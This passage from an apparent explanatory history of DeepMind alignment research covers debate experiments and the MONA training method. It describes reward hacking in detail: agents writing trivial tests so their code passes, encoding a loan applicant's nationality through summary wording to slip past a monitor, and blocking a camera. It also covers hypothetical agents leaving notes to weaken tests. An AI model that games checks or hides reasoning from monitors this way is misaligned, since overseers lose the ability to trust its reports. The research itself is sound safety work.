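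Direct answering is a harder baseline for debate to beat. On the article tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than when answering without the article, but judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the questions without an article, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, by a margin that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate made no difference. The difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was too small to distinguish from chance, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone. The researchers put most weight on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

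Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on judges' accuracy, and neither did letting debaters write four arguments and submit the most persuasive. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either lowered their accuracy or left it unchanged, perhaps because they then focused less on the debaters' better reasoning.

The open versions come closer to how developers would use debate in training, and their results were more encouraging. The strong model chose the right answer for 88% of the article questions, 84% of the questions without an article and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed would score 88% on the article questions, but training on that judge's verdicts would reward all the model's mistakes. Compared with open consultancy,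 judges in open debate did slightly worse when the strong model was right and much better when it was wrong.

Shah and colleagues drew three disappointments from these experiments in their August 2024 summary:

- Where the judge lacks information, theory suggests that debate should be about as good as giving the judge all of it, but debate did significantly worse.
- Where the judge has the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one.
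- There was only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, which has to be true if debate is to work for superhuman systems.

Their explanation was that the models were poor judges, since the arguments seemed quite good. Kenton and colleagues found partial support for this when they read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 on logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The 12 on commonly believed falsehoods were more mixed, and in half of them the question was ambiguous. However, an earlier experiment with human judges points to a different weakness, in how well models argue. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate helped those judges when skilled people did the arguing but not when GPT-4 did.

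The study gave the debaters instructions but didn't train them to win, while the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters trained until their strategies are stable. The debaters' developers had already trained them to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever one had to defend a falsehood. The figures come from a first test on models from 2023 and 2024, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

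In 2024 the team planned to train the judges to resemble human judges and then to train the debaters through debate. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the amplified oversight group's effort was going into experiments with various forms of debate, which the group had not yet published. The team's papers therefore don't show whether the plan closed the three gaps.

### AI help for human fact-checkers

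In 2025 the team published a study with human judges, *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, which examined how AI assistance can help people check factual claims in an AI system's output. According to Shah and Farquhar, giving people evidence that an AI system had gathered helped a lot. Also showing them the assistant's reasoning and confidence, for example, could make them trust the assistant too much and lower their overall accuracy.

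This resembles what happened in open consultancy, where weak models went along with a single adviser whether or not it was right. People can check evidence, but they may skip the checking when they are given a confident verdict. Fact-checking is still an easy case for human oversight because the raters can understand the claims, so the result doesn't show how people would do with arguments they could barely follow.

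### The team's three bets in 2024

In the August 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues named amplified oversight as one of the team's three "big bets" of the previous year and a half. The other two were *frontier safety*, which meant testing whether new models have dangerous abilities and helping Google prepare for them, and *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what the components of a neural network compute. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by the summer of 2024. It had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted as part of it.

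Shah and colleagues did not think the bets were a complete plan. They wrote that even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough, because goal misgeneralization could still occur. They expected to need other methods too, such as monitoring systems during use and training them on deliberately difficult cases.

The summary lists the causal research separately from the three bets, as a long-running stream of work that the team did largely with outside collaborators. Shah and colleagues described its practical use as informing methods that make AI systems safer by managing their incentives, such as supervising a system's process.

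## 2025: MONA, a training method tested on language models

In 2025 the DeepMind team applied its theory of incentives to training a language model. Farquhar and colleagues published MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) in the proceedings of that July's International Conference on Machine Learning. MONA trains agents on tasks that take several steps, and aims to keep them from learning harmful plans, even ones that the people overseeing them would not recognise as harmful.

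### Reward hacking in one step or in several

*Single-step reward hacking* earns undeserved reward with one action. For example, a sycophantic chatbot can raise its rating by flattering the user in a single reply. *Multi-step reward hacking* needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The vacuum cleaner earns nothing for tipping out its bin, but it can't earn a second point for the same dust without doing so.

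The designer decides what counts as a step, which may be one turn of a conversation, one request to a website, or an hour of work on a research task. David Lindner, a research scientist on the team and co-author of the paper, pointed out in a June 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025) that training from human feedback usually treats each reply as a complete task, so it already has a horizon of one step. MONA makes a difference when developers train agents on longer tasks. Lindner suggested that they might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

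MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but not for the single-step kind. Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because they assume that people can judge one action more easily than a long series of actions, and that a hack within one step usually does less harm. An agent has few ways to mislead its overseer in one action, but over many steps it can move into situations that no person has experienced. Lindner added that people who no longer understand a situation may trust the numerical reward more than their own judgement. The designer can also choose steps short enough to limit the damage any one of them could do. The researchers argue for these assumptions, but their experiments don't test them.

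### Putting the foresight into the reward

An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward is no use for most long tasks, because the benefits of early actions often come much later. Training can take the future into account in two ways.

An agent can learn long-term plans in two ways. Ordinary RL credits each action with the rewards that follow, even if the plan exploits a mistake in the reward. Alternatively, the overseer can predict how useful an action will be later and include this prediction in the reward for the action itself. An agent trained only in this second way gains from a long-term plan only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense. The agent may still do things that the overseer couldn't, for example by working much faster or by explaining a new strategy convincingly.

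In symbols, suppose a task has T steps and the agent is choosing its action at step i. Let rᵢ be the immediate reward for that action, such as a point for finishing the task, and let Aᵢ be the overseer's *approval*, the prediction of how useful the action will be later. If ordinary RL has access to the same approval, it trains the agent to maximise

E[(rᵢ + Aᵢ) + γ(rᵢ₊₁ + Aᵢ₊₁) + γ²(rᵢ₊₂ + Aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ(r_T + A_T)]

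where E is the expected value and γ the discount. MONA trains the agent to maximise

E[rᵢ + Aᵢ]

The optimization is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because it leaves out the later terms, but the approval is *non-myopic* because Aᵢ is a judgement about the future. When the vacuum cleaner tips out its bin, rᵢ is 0. Aᵢ is also low, because an overseer would see no use in dumping dust on a clean floor, even without knowing that the robot could score twice with the same dust. If the robot sucks the dust up again a minute later, it earns a point, but MONA doesn't credit any of that point to the tipping.

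The overseer must decide whether to approve an action without checking what it leads to. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the overseer may listen to the agent's explanation, ask another language model, or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. A step reward calculated backwards from the final result would not qualify, because it would reintroduce the later rewards.

The researchers took the term "approval" from Christiano, who proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. They say his proposal had a similar conceptual aim, which they turned into a formal objective they could test. Lindner told Filan that Christiano's post already contained many of the relevant ideas. Lindner also mentioned the work Uesato led at DeepMind on decoupled approval and on feedback for the steps of a solution. The recommender that earns reward only for the clicks predicted from a user's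 original opinions is a special case of MONA that omits the immediate reward.

The project began as a study of step-by-step feedback, or process supervision. Lindner said some people had used this term for exactly what MONA does, but it later came to mean rewarding each step while still training the agent on the sum of all the rewards. An agent trained on the sum has an incentive to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score, so ordinary RL favours a disguised bad process over an honest one if the disguised one scores higher. The team therefore wanted a new name, though Lindner expected the meaning of "MONA" to drift too in about two years.

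### What the causal diagrams prove

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 3.1, compares what MONA agents and ordinary RL agents have an incentive to control. Under the theorem, when a MONA agent takes the action aᵢ, which brings about the state sᵢ, it has an instrumental control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢ and Aᵢ, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has this incentive on sᵢ, rᵢ, and all later states and rewards.

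The proof uses the path criterion from the 2021 paper on agent incentives, which allows the incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the agent's decision through the variable to a utility. Consider the first action in a task of three steps. Each state affects the next one and also determines the reward at that step, so the diagram for ordinary RL contains the path

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

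Ordinary RL trains the agent on all the rewards, so r₃ is a utility. The path to r₃ goes through every state, and similar, shorter paths end at r₁ and r₂, so the agent can have an incentive to control every state.

Under MONA, the utilities for the first action are r₁ and A₁ only. The paths that reach them are

a₁ → s₁ → r₁

a₁ → s₁ → A₁

The first action still affects s₂, s₃ and the later rewards, because the training method doesn't change how the environment works. But no arrow runs from any of these to r₁ or A₁, so the agent has no incentive to control them. This is also why the approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences. If the overseer waited to see s₂ before giving the approval, the diagram would gain an arrow from s₂ to A₁, and the agent would again have an incentive to control s₂.

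The path criterion can rule out an incentive but can only show that one is possible, so the theorem doesn't establish that an ordinary RL agent will have an incentive to control its later rewards in a particular task. This is one reason to run experiments as well.

Under the theorem, a MONA agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, A₁. The agent could raise the approval with a good plan, but also by giving a misleading explanation of a bad plan or by flattering the overseer, and the diagram has the same arrows in each case. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will try to make its plan look as good as possible and may use its single step to get a high rating by any means available. MONA therefore depends on an overseer that the agent can't easily fool within one step, and better oversight methods such as debate might help to provide one.

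### Writing the tests for its own code

The first experiment models a developer who can't fully check an agent's work and relies on the agent to help measure it. The agent, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a simple programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle with three given sides is isosceles. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Then it wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

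The tests also earned a reward. A second copy of Flash, which was not trained during the experiment, rated each test on whether the input was valid and the expected output correct. A test scored 1 if it met both conditions and 0.3 if it met one, and the reward was the average score. The rater's instructions did not include checking whether the ten tests covered the problem well. This reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program.

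An agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but so easy that almost any program passes them. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 1 and the agent's best program passes 60% of them. Trivial tests get a rating of 0.9, because the rater finds it odd that they are all alike, but a one-line program passes every one.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total credited to the tests by ordinary RL | Total credited to the tests by MONA |
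|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with the program's reward as well, so trivial tests come out ahead by 0.39. A stricter rater would hardly help. Even if it rated trivial tests 0, the agent would lose only 0.1 on the tests and gain 0.4 on the program. MONA credits the test-writing step only with its own reward, so thorough tests lead by 0.01 and nothing offsets that lead. In the second step, the agent gets the most reward by writing a program that passes the tests it has already written.

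The researchers trained the model several times with each method, using different random seeds, and used the same rewards for both. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation, along with reliable tests that the agent never saw. Ordinary RL earned more of the training reward, but MONA produced better programs, as measured by the hidden tests.

Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps. By this stage, on a problem that asked for a function to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text, the agent trained with ordinary RL tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, when asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers, the ordinary RL agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged.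 The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Later the ordinary RL agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

Farquhar and colleagues also report that the MONA agent learned to write good tests even when they exposed it to attempts with trivial ones. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, so MONA's better result isn't only because its agent never discovered this cheat.

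The result depends partly on the rater. Filan pointed out that if the rater judged only correctness, trivial tests would earn as much as thorough ones, and MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner agreed that the rewards would be similar, but expected the agent to keep writing normal tests because nothing would push it away from its initial habits. Filan doubted this, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner thought that in practice the rater also tended to score fuller tests higher, although its instructions didn't mention them, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agent didn't cheat. The team never ran the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

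Such an experiment could go badly for MONA, because thorough tests are harder to get right. In the capitalising problem, the MONA agent gave the wrong expected output for one of its sentences, so a rater that checked only correctness would have marked it down for attempting thorough tests. Lindner defended the imperfect rater as a fair stand-in for a person, who might miss the cheat but still find ten identical tests strange. On this view, MONA needs an overseer who rates preparation for the cheat a little lower than honest work, even without understanding the cheat.

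The agent also sometimes cheated within a single step, by writing a program that listed the inputs from its tests and returned the expected output for each instead of solving the problem. MONA does not prevent this, so the researchers relied on the penalty for long code to discourage it.

### Hiding a fact from a monitor

The second experiment models an agent that appears to reason in the approved way while secretly using information it should ignore. Gemini 1.5 Flash again worked in two steps. It summarized the important facts in a loan application, then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. A monitor, another copy of Flash that was not being trained, rated from 0 to 10 how much each summary mentioned or hinted at nationality, and the agent lost up to 1 point based on the rating.

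The researchers generated the applications themselves, so that they knew exactly how useful each fact was. They first marked an application as one to accept if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then reversed this for a random 30% of cases. Finally they made the accepted applicants Welsh and the rejected ones English. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The agent earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. The best it could do without nationality was to follow cash flow, which earns an average of

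0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

An agent that used nationality could earn 1.

In five runs with different random seeds, the MONA agent scored close to 0.4, while the agent trained with ordinary RL achieved a nearly perfect score. Both had average monitor penalties below 0.002, so the monitor detected almost nothing wrong with either. To confirm that information about nationality was still reaching the second step under ordinary RL, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer they counted as right. This greatly reduced the ordinary RL agent's score and did not affect the MONA agent's. The ordinary RL agent had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the wording of its summaries and to recover it when it made the decision.

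This kind of concealment, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, is called *steganography*. Farquhar and colleagues think they were the first to show that it can arise from normal RL training of a language model, without anyone suggesting a code. They conclude that developers who train an agent against a monitor should not use ordinary RL over the whole task unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

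In one run of the experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. It still kept nationality out of its summaries and concealed it in the wording. The researchers think that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL began, and that this shaped what it tried during training. The reward for right decisions gave the agent a reason to pass the information along, and its reluctance may explain why it did so covertly. The result is therefore better evidence that ordinary RL can produce concealment than that the monitor's penalty caused it.

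The researchers also tested whether the hack needed both steps. They had a copy of Flash without RL training make the decisions from each agent's summaries, and measured how far its score fell below the agent's own, as a percentage of the agent's score. For the MONA agent this gap was about 50%, because it wrote neutral summaries and had learned in the second step how to judge them. For the ordinary RL agent the gap was small at first, so its summaries alone were enough to sway the untrained copy. The gap later grew to about the size of MONA's, which suggests that the agent had found a better hack in which its two steps worked together. By the paper's definition, only this later strategy was clearly multi-step reward hacking.

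Filan pointed out that even with MONA, an agent not trying to hide anything might write slightly different summaries for Welsh and English applicants. Rewarding right answers in the second step would then encourage the agent to use the difference. Lindner guessed that the agent didn't learn to do this because the training was too weak or the model not good enough to pick up such traces, and he thought that harder training might still produce the problem. He added that such accidents are more likely when the hidden information is a single yes-or-no fact than when it is something complicated.

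The approval in this experiment was also much simpler than the method's name suggests, since it only penalized mentioning nationality and didn't reward the agent for writing a useful summary. The MONA agent could still make decent decisions because the applications held only about five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could easily repeat them all. On a task where the agent has to work out what will matter later, the overseer's approval would have to guide it.

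### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a small grid world, usually four cells by four, instead of a language model. This setup, adapted from one that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015, allowed the researchers to study longer tasks and vary the quality of the approval. An agent can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner, but the designers want it to push in one box and stop. A camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole.

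If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 16, the intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. So an agent that looks far enough ahead will block the camera.

The researchers trained the agent by *value iteration*, an algorithm that calculates the most reward the agent can get from each state in one step, then in two steps, and so on. Stopping after M rounds gives an agent with an optimization horizon of M steps. Setting M to 1 gives MONA and setting it to 50 gives ordinary RL, so the researchers could try all the horizons in between.

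They based the approval on how well a policy that behaves as intended would do from each state. Moving one step closer to pushing in the first box leads to a state valued about 0.02 higher than moving one step further away does. A MONA agent only needs to follow these differences to get the box into the hole. Moving a box in front of the camera takes the agent out of its way, so the approval falls.

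With accurate approval, the MONA agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. The researchers then added random noise to the approval to represent an overseer with poor judgement. The largest noise they describe had a standard deviation of 0.9, easily enough to hide a difference of 0.02. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, because it had to find the real reward itself. Even then, the researchers could choose a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. They could do this only because they could see which behaviour was the hack, and a designer who can't recognise the hack would have to guess the right horizon.

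Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to get a box into the hole, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. In this world, the short horizon prevents the hack, and the approval makes the agent competent.

The researchers varied the setup to test how far this result holds. The pattern stayed the same on a larger grid. With translucent boxes, the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera, so the hack took longer and a longer horizon was safe. The researchers also replaced value iteration with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm for training neural networks. On average across ten trials, MONA led to the intended behaviour and ordinary RL led to the hack.

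One of these variations tests two explanations of why MONA works. A short horizon might keep an agent from discovering a hack, or it might stop training from rewarding a hack the agent has already found. The researchers started PPO from an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box, in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed. This is better evidence for the effect on incentives than the coding and loan experiments provide, but the approval was nearly perfect and the agent was a small network in a world of sixteen cells.

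### How artificial the experiments were

Farquhar and colleagues worked hard to build settings in which simple training would produce reward hacking that was easy to see. In the coding task, they instructed the model to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. Flash was already good at these problems after its normal training, so without this handicap RL would have had little to improve. Early in training the model did badly, for example by returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. The researchers believe the instruction subtly changed what the model tried and learned. The experiment is therefore evidence about which tests each method favours, but little evidence of how good a coding agent MONA would produce.

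Lindner told Filan that the team hadn't achieved the very realistic demonstrations it had hoped for. The team had started with far more complex versions of the coding task and with settings with several agents. More than a year before the interview, when it tried these, language-model agents rarely attempted sensible strategies, so RL had little to reinforce. He expected this to be much easier by 2025. He also accepted the criticism that nobody would build a coding agent the way the team did, and described the experiments as models of particular kinds of misbehaviour.

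The team abandoned one such setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit for each item, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price it paid. Each agent was guaranteed the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA, which trained them on one auction at a time, to teach them to bid up to their limits. Instead, both methods produced agents that bid up to their limits. The ordinary RL agents sometimes tried coordinating, and earned more when they did, but they never kept it up. The researchers blame the long runs and the fact that two agents were learning at once. When ordinary RL fails to find a hack that its incentives allow, an experiment can't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

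### Who did the work

Shah and Farquhar set the project's original goals. Farquhar was in charge of the team and did most of the writing. Vikrant Varma led the technical side and also ran the loan experiment. Lindner was responsible for the coding experiment, which grew out of a pilot by David Elson and Ian Goodfellow. Elson also ran the research on a setting that the team left out of the main paper. Caleb Biddulph designed and carried out the grid-world experiments under Lindner's management.

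Lindner trained language models to write tests and also led the mathematical work on the formal objective and the theorem, with advice from Farquhar and Shah. Farquhar had already worked with Everitt on path-specific objectives. Everitt is not an author of the MONA paper, but he talked with the researchers about how to apply the causal diagrams to their method. Uesato discussed step-by-step feedback with them and contributed early ideas for the coding task.

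## 2025–2026: where MONA can still fail and what it costs

MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what the agent's action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately broke this condition in the loan task, in which the agent should ignore whether the applicant is English or Welsh. This time they passed each of the agent's summaries to a frozen model, which accepted or rejected the application, and used the resulting score as the approval.

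The setup resembles decoupled approval because the agent gains nothing by passing a message to its later self. But it can gain by passing one to the frozen model, and it quickly learned to do so by expressing nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model's decisions followed that tone.

The agent trained with ordinary RL had used tone in a similar way. Its summary of an application from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 noted her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income.

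### How a careful overseer can reward a hack

The vacuum cleaner example shows why this happens. Suppose the approval for each action is the discounted number of points a tidy overseer would earn by taking over afterwards. The overseer sucks up any dust on the floor and then sits still. In the second minute, the dust is in the bin. If the robot sits still, the overseer has nothing to collect, so the approval is 0. If the robot tips out its bin, the overseer sucks up the dust and earns a point, so the approval is 0.9 when γ is 0.9.

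The robot therefore learns to tip, even though the overseer would never do so and the robot optimizes over only a single step. An overseer asked only whether tipping looked useful would have said no.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. *Predicting how the overseer would finish.* The overseer imagines completing the task personally and approves an action if it would help. The agent can't learn a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out.
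2. *Predicting how useful the action is.* The overseer assumes that the agent will carry on, but doesn't watch what it does next. This allows more plans, because people can judge many plans that they couldn't have made. The researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.
3. *Asking a better forecaster*, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, without telling the overseer that the score would come from cheating.
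4. *Having the overseer finish the task*, in a simulator or in reality, and using the score. This blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent gains by nudging the overseer into completing one. The frozen model and the tidy overseer both fail in this way.
5. *Having the agent finish the task in a simulator.* With a perfect simulator, the incentives are the same as in ordinary RL. Real simulators leave things out, and the agent at least has no incentive to exploit whatever is missing.
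6. *Running the whole task for real* and calculating the approval from the rewards, as RL would. This is ordinary RL under another name.

The researchers expect the later methods to earn more measured reward but be less safe. They left it to others to test this in a realistic setting.

Farquhar and colleagues allow some exceptions to MONA's rule against looking at results. Below their blog post on the paper, a reader worried that an agent operating a computer would learn actions that look good to its overseer but achieve nothing. The reply said that when booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. It also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

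### Foreseeing the result but not the method

An overseer who judges actions by imagining their outcomes, without observing them, can still approve a hack. Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, argued this in his 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. As Filan retold it to David Lindner, an AI system is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. The finished book would be propaganda for AI, but the overseer notices only that it would sell well and approves the paragraph. The agent then has an incentive to begin such a book, even though training optimizes only the current step.

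Lindner accepted that the bad strategy could earn the most reward under MONA. He doubted that an agent would learn it, because training changes a model in small steps and each step would have to raise approval. Filan replied with a story, which he admitted was unrealistic, in which an agent does learn it. An AI system that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees giving a thumbs up in that state, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. A slightly stronger chemical would then earn slightly more approval. Lindner had no argument against the story as told, but he thought the weak point was that the overseer relied on a future rating instead of judging the action itself.

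Lindner and Filan agreed that MONA fails when the overseer correctly predicts the good result but doesn't see how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the preparations for a hack, and neither will one who foresees it and understands how it comes about. Lindner thought the failure unlikely with a person who thinks a plan through. Filan thought it could easily happen when the agent proposes to set up something that will pursue a goal by itself, such as a company or another program, because the overseer can see what the company is for but not what it will do to make a profit. Lindner agreed that approving such a proposal would make the approval depend on the final result again, and said the team had no general answer to this problem.

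The grid-world experiments with noisy approval don't settle the disagreement. Lindner called random noise a fairly benign error, since it would rarely favour every step of a hack. A consistent bias could be worse. He considers it an open question whether people have biases that favour the preparations for reward hacking.

### Replacing the perfect overseer with a trained one

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tested a more realistic source of approval in the same grid world. He also repackaged the public code for the camera experiment and checked the data that the DeepMind team had released. In that data, ordinary RL hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures don't come from a new training run.

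In his own experiments, he replaced the nearly perfect approval with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to lead to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

None of the agents Heath trained with learned approval went back to frequent hacking, but the best one behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and failed the task in nearly all other cases. He trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so longer training might produce either a competent agent or a cheating one.

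The design also limits what a better result could show. One classifier learns to recognise the hack from labelled examples, but MONA's main promise is that it works when nobody can label such examples.

### What good approval can achieve

MONA would be of little use if it only produced agents as good as their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about how good a MONA agent can get. Both concern approval calculated from a policy π. Let v(s) be the *value* of a state s, which is the expected return if π acts from there on. If an action a in state s leads to a new state s′, the MONA agent picks the action with the highest

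r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward and the rest is the approval.

If π is the best possible policy, the MONA agent is optimal too. The best action in any state is by definition the one with the highest immediate reward plus the value of acting optimally afterwards, and the formula selects that action. The agent doesn't need to look ahead because the approval already includes the value of later actions.

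If π is an imperfect expert, the MONA agent still earns at least as much reward as the expert. In each state, the agent could choose the expert's action, so the action it picks must score at least as high, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Replacing the expert with the agent one step at a time therefore never lowers the total reward. An agent that perfectly imitated the expert could only match it, which is why the researchers consider MONA more suitable for superhuman systems.

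Both theorems measure success by the reward the designer wrote, so they prove nothing about safety. The tidy overseer of the vacuum cleaner is an expert in this sense. It earns one point in six minutes, while the MONA agent that learns from its values earns three because the agent keeps tipping out the dust. Approval from the best possible policy also favors tipping. In the second minute, it is 1.63 for tipping and 1.47 for sitting still. The kind of approval that makes MONA provably competent also depends on outcomes.

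The theorems also assume perfect optimization. One reader of the blog post asked how MONA compares in practice with letting the overseer choose every action. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the agent's true performance rose during training in the language-model experiments. This suggested that the agent had come to do better than the overseer would have, since both started as the same model. They added that this wasn't quite right for the coding task, where they had told the agent, but not the overseer, to be a bad programmer. Part of the feedback also came from running code and checking loan decisions rather than from the overseer's opinion.

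### Good moves that nobody would approve

An agent that earns approval only for plans its overseer understands will also miss good plans the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, questioned the example. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and he thought hard about it when he came back instead of dismissing it. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to follow the idea. Filan guessed that a strong amateur would not have rated it highly, but a top professional might have. He thought some of the opening moves that later programs discovered were better examples. Their merit becomes clear only about ten moves later, in a game that typically lasts about 200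 moves.

He proposed an experiment to measure how much performance MONA gives up. A researcher would train a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, and see how far the new program surpassed its teacher. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it, but had no plans to run it at DeepMind. Lindner expected MONA to produce clearly superhuman systems, though not to match the best that ordinary RL could achieve with a correct reward. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he would never have thought of it himself. If people can judge ideas so much better than they can invent them, a system that learns from their judgement has a lot of room to improve. He hoped such a system could, for example, automate much of alignment research.

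Approval also costs money. A one-step horizon saves some computation, but Lindner agreed that collecting approval would probably cost more than this saves. However, in some experiments MONA agents needed less data because they found good first steps more easily and then explored from there.

Lindner didn't claim that MONA is better than other ways of limiting optimization. Filan suspected that quantilisation, which picks at random among fairly good options, would perform better but be harder to set up. Lindner saw no clear winner in theory, because a designer can make either method more or less cautious, and he wanted somebody to compare them in practice.

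### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Lengthening the horizon does not always trade safety for performance. In the camera world, a longer horizon made the agent more capable and, past some point, made it hack. Farquhar and colleagues tried to prove that this pattern holds in general, but found a counterexample. In it, an agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path and then collects three rewards. Lindner recalled to Filan that the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower, which add up to the totals in the paper.

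| Rewards the agent counts | Upper path | Lower path | Path it takes | What it earns in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | −1 | Upper | 91 |
| First two | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| All three | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The agent that looks one step ahead takes the better path by luck, while the agent that looks two steps ahead takes the worse one. Only an agent that counts every reward is sure to do at least as well as the others.

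The same kind of luck can weaken the protection against hacking. Suppose a hack takes ten steps and the agent's horizon is four. If the first steps happen to earn a good reward by themselves, the agent will take them anyway, and may then be close enough to the payoff to see the rest of the hack. The researchers think that stumbling into a hack this way is much less dangerous than training that searches for one, because hacks that look good and do real harm are hard to find by accident. This is a judgement about the world that they couldn't turn into a theorem, and Lindner said they never found a set of assumptions they were happy with. Filan suggested assuming that each reward is usually close to the one before it, so that a longer view is normally a better guide. Lindner preferred this to the team's own attempts, but nobody had worked out the details.

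### Planning that training did not ask for

Ngo's essay also raises a problem that no choice of approval would remove. A short horizon limits what training rewards, but the trained network may still plan ahead. Language models are a mild example, because their basic training rewards them for predicting the next word, yet they produce coherent paragraphs.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained with MONA might reason about its own goals and how it works, then use a single step to commit its future selves to a course that serves those goals. For instance, a coding agent could leave a note in a project file telling its later steps to weaken the tests. MONA gives it no incentive to do this. But an agent's goals need not match its reward, as goal misgeneralization shows, and agents that do well in other respects might also tend to think of leaving such a note. Farquhar and colleagues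 add that if developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, that character may pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

The researchers credit Ngo with much of this concern and concede that MONA doesn't guarantee against it. They don't think it is inevitable, and they believe RL gives developers finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than anyone has over how people relate to theirs. One reader compared the agent's steps to generations in an economic model, where each generation looks after itself and may try to restrict what the next can do. The researchers hoped for little conflict between the steps, because a good overseer would approve plans that span all of them, but agreed that a bad overseer could cause such conflict.

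There is little evidence so far on whether MONA would correct a capable model that was trying to preserve its plans. Such a model might choose actions that its overseer approves of, so training would have nothing to correct. The agent that unlearned camera-blocking under MONA was a small network that couldn't reason about its own training.

### How large a step should be

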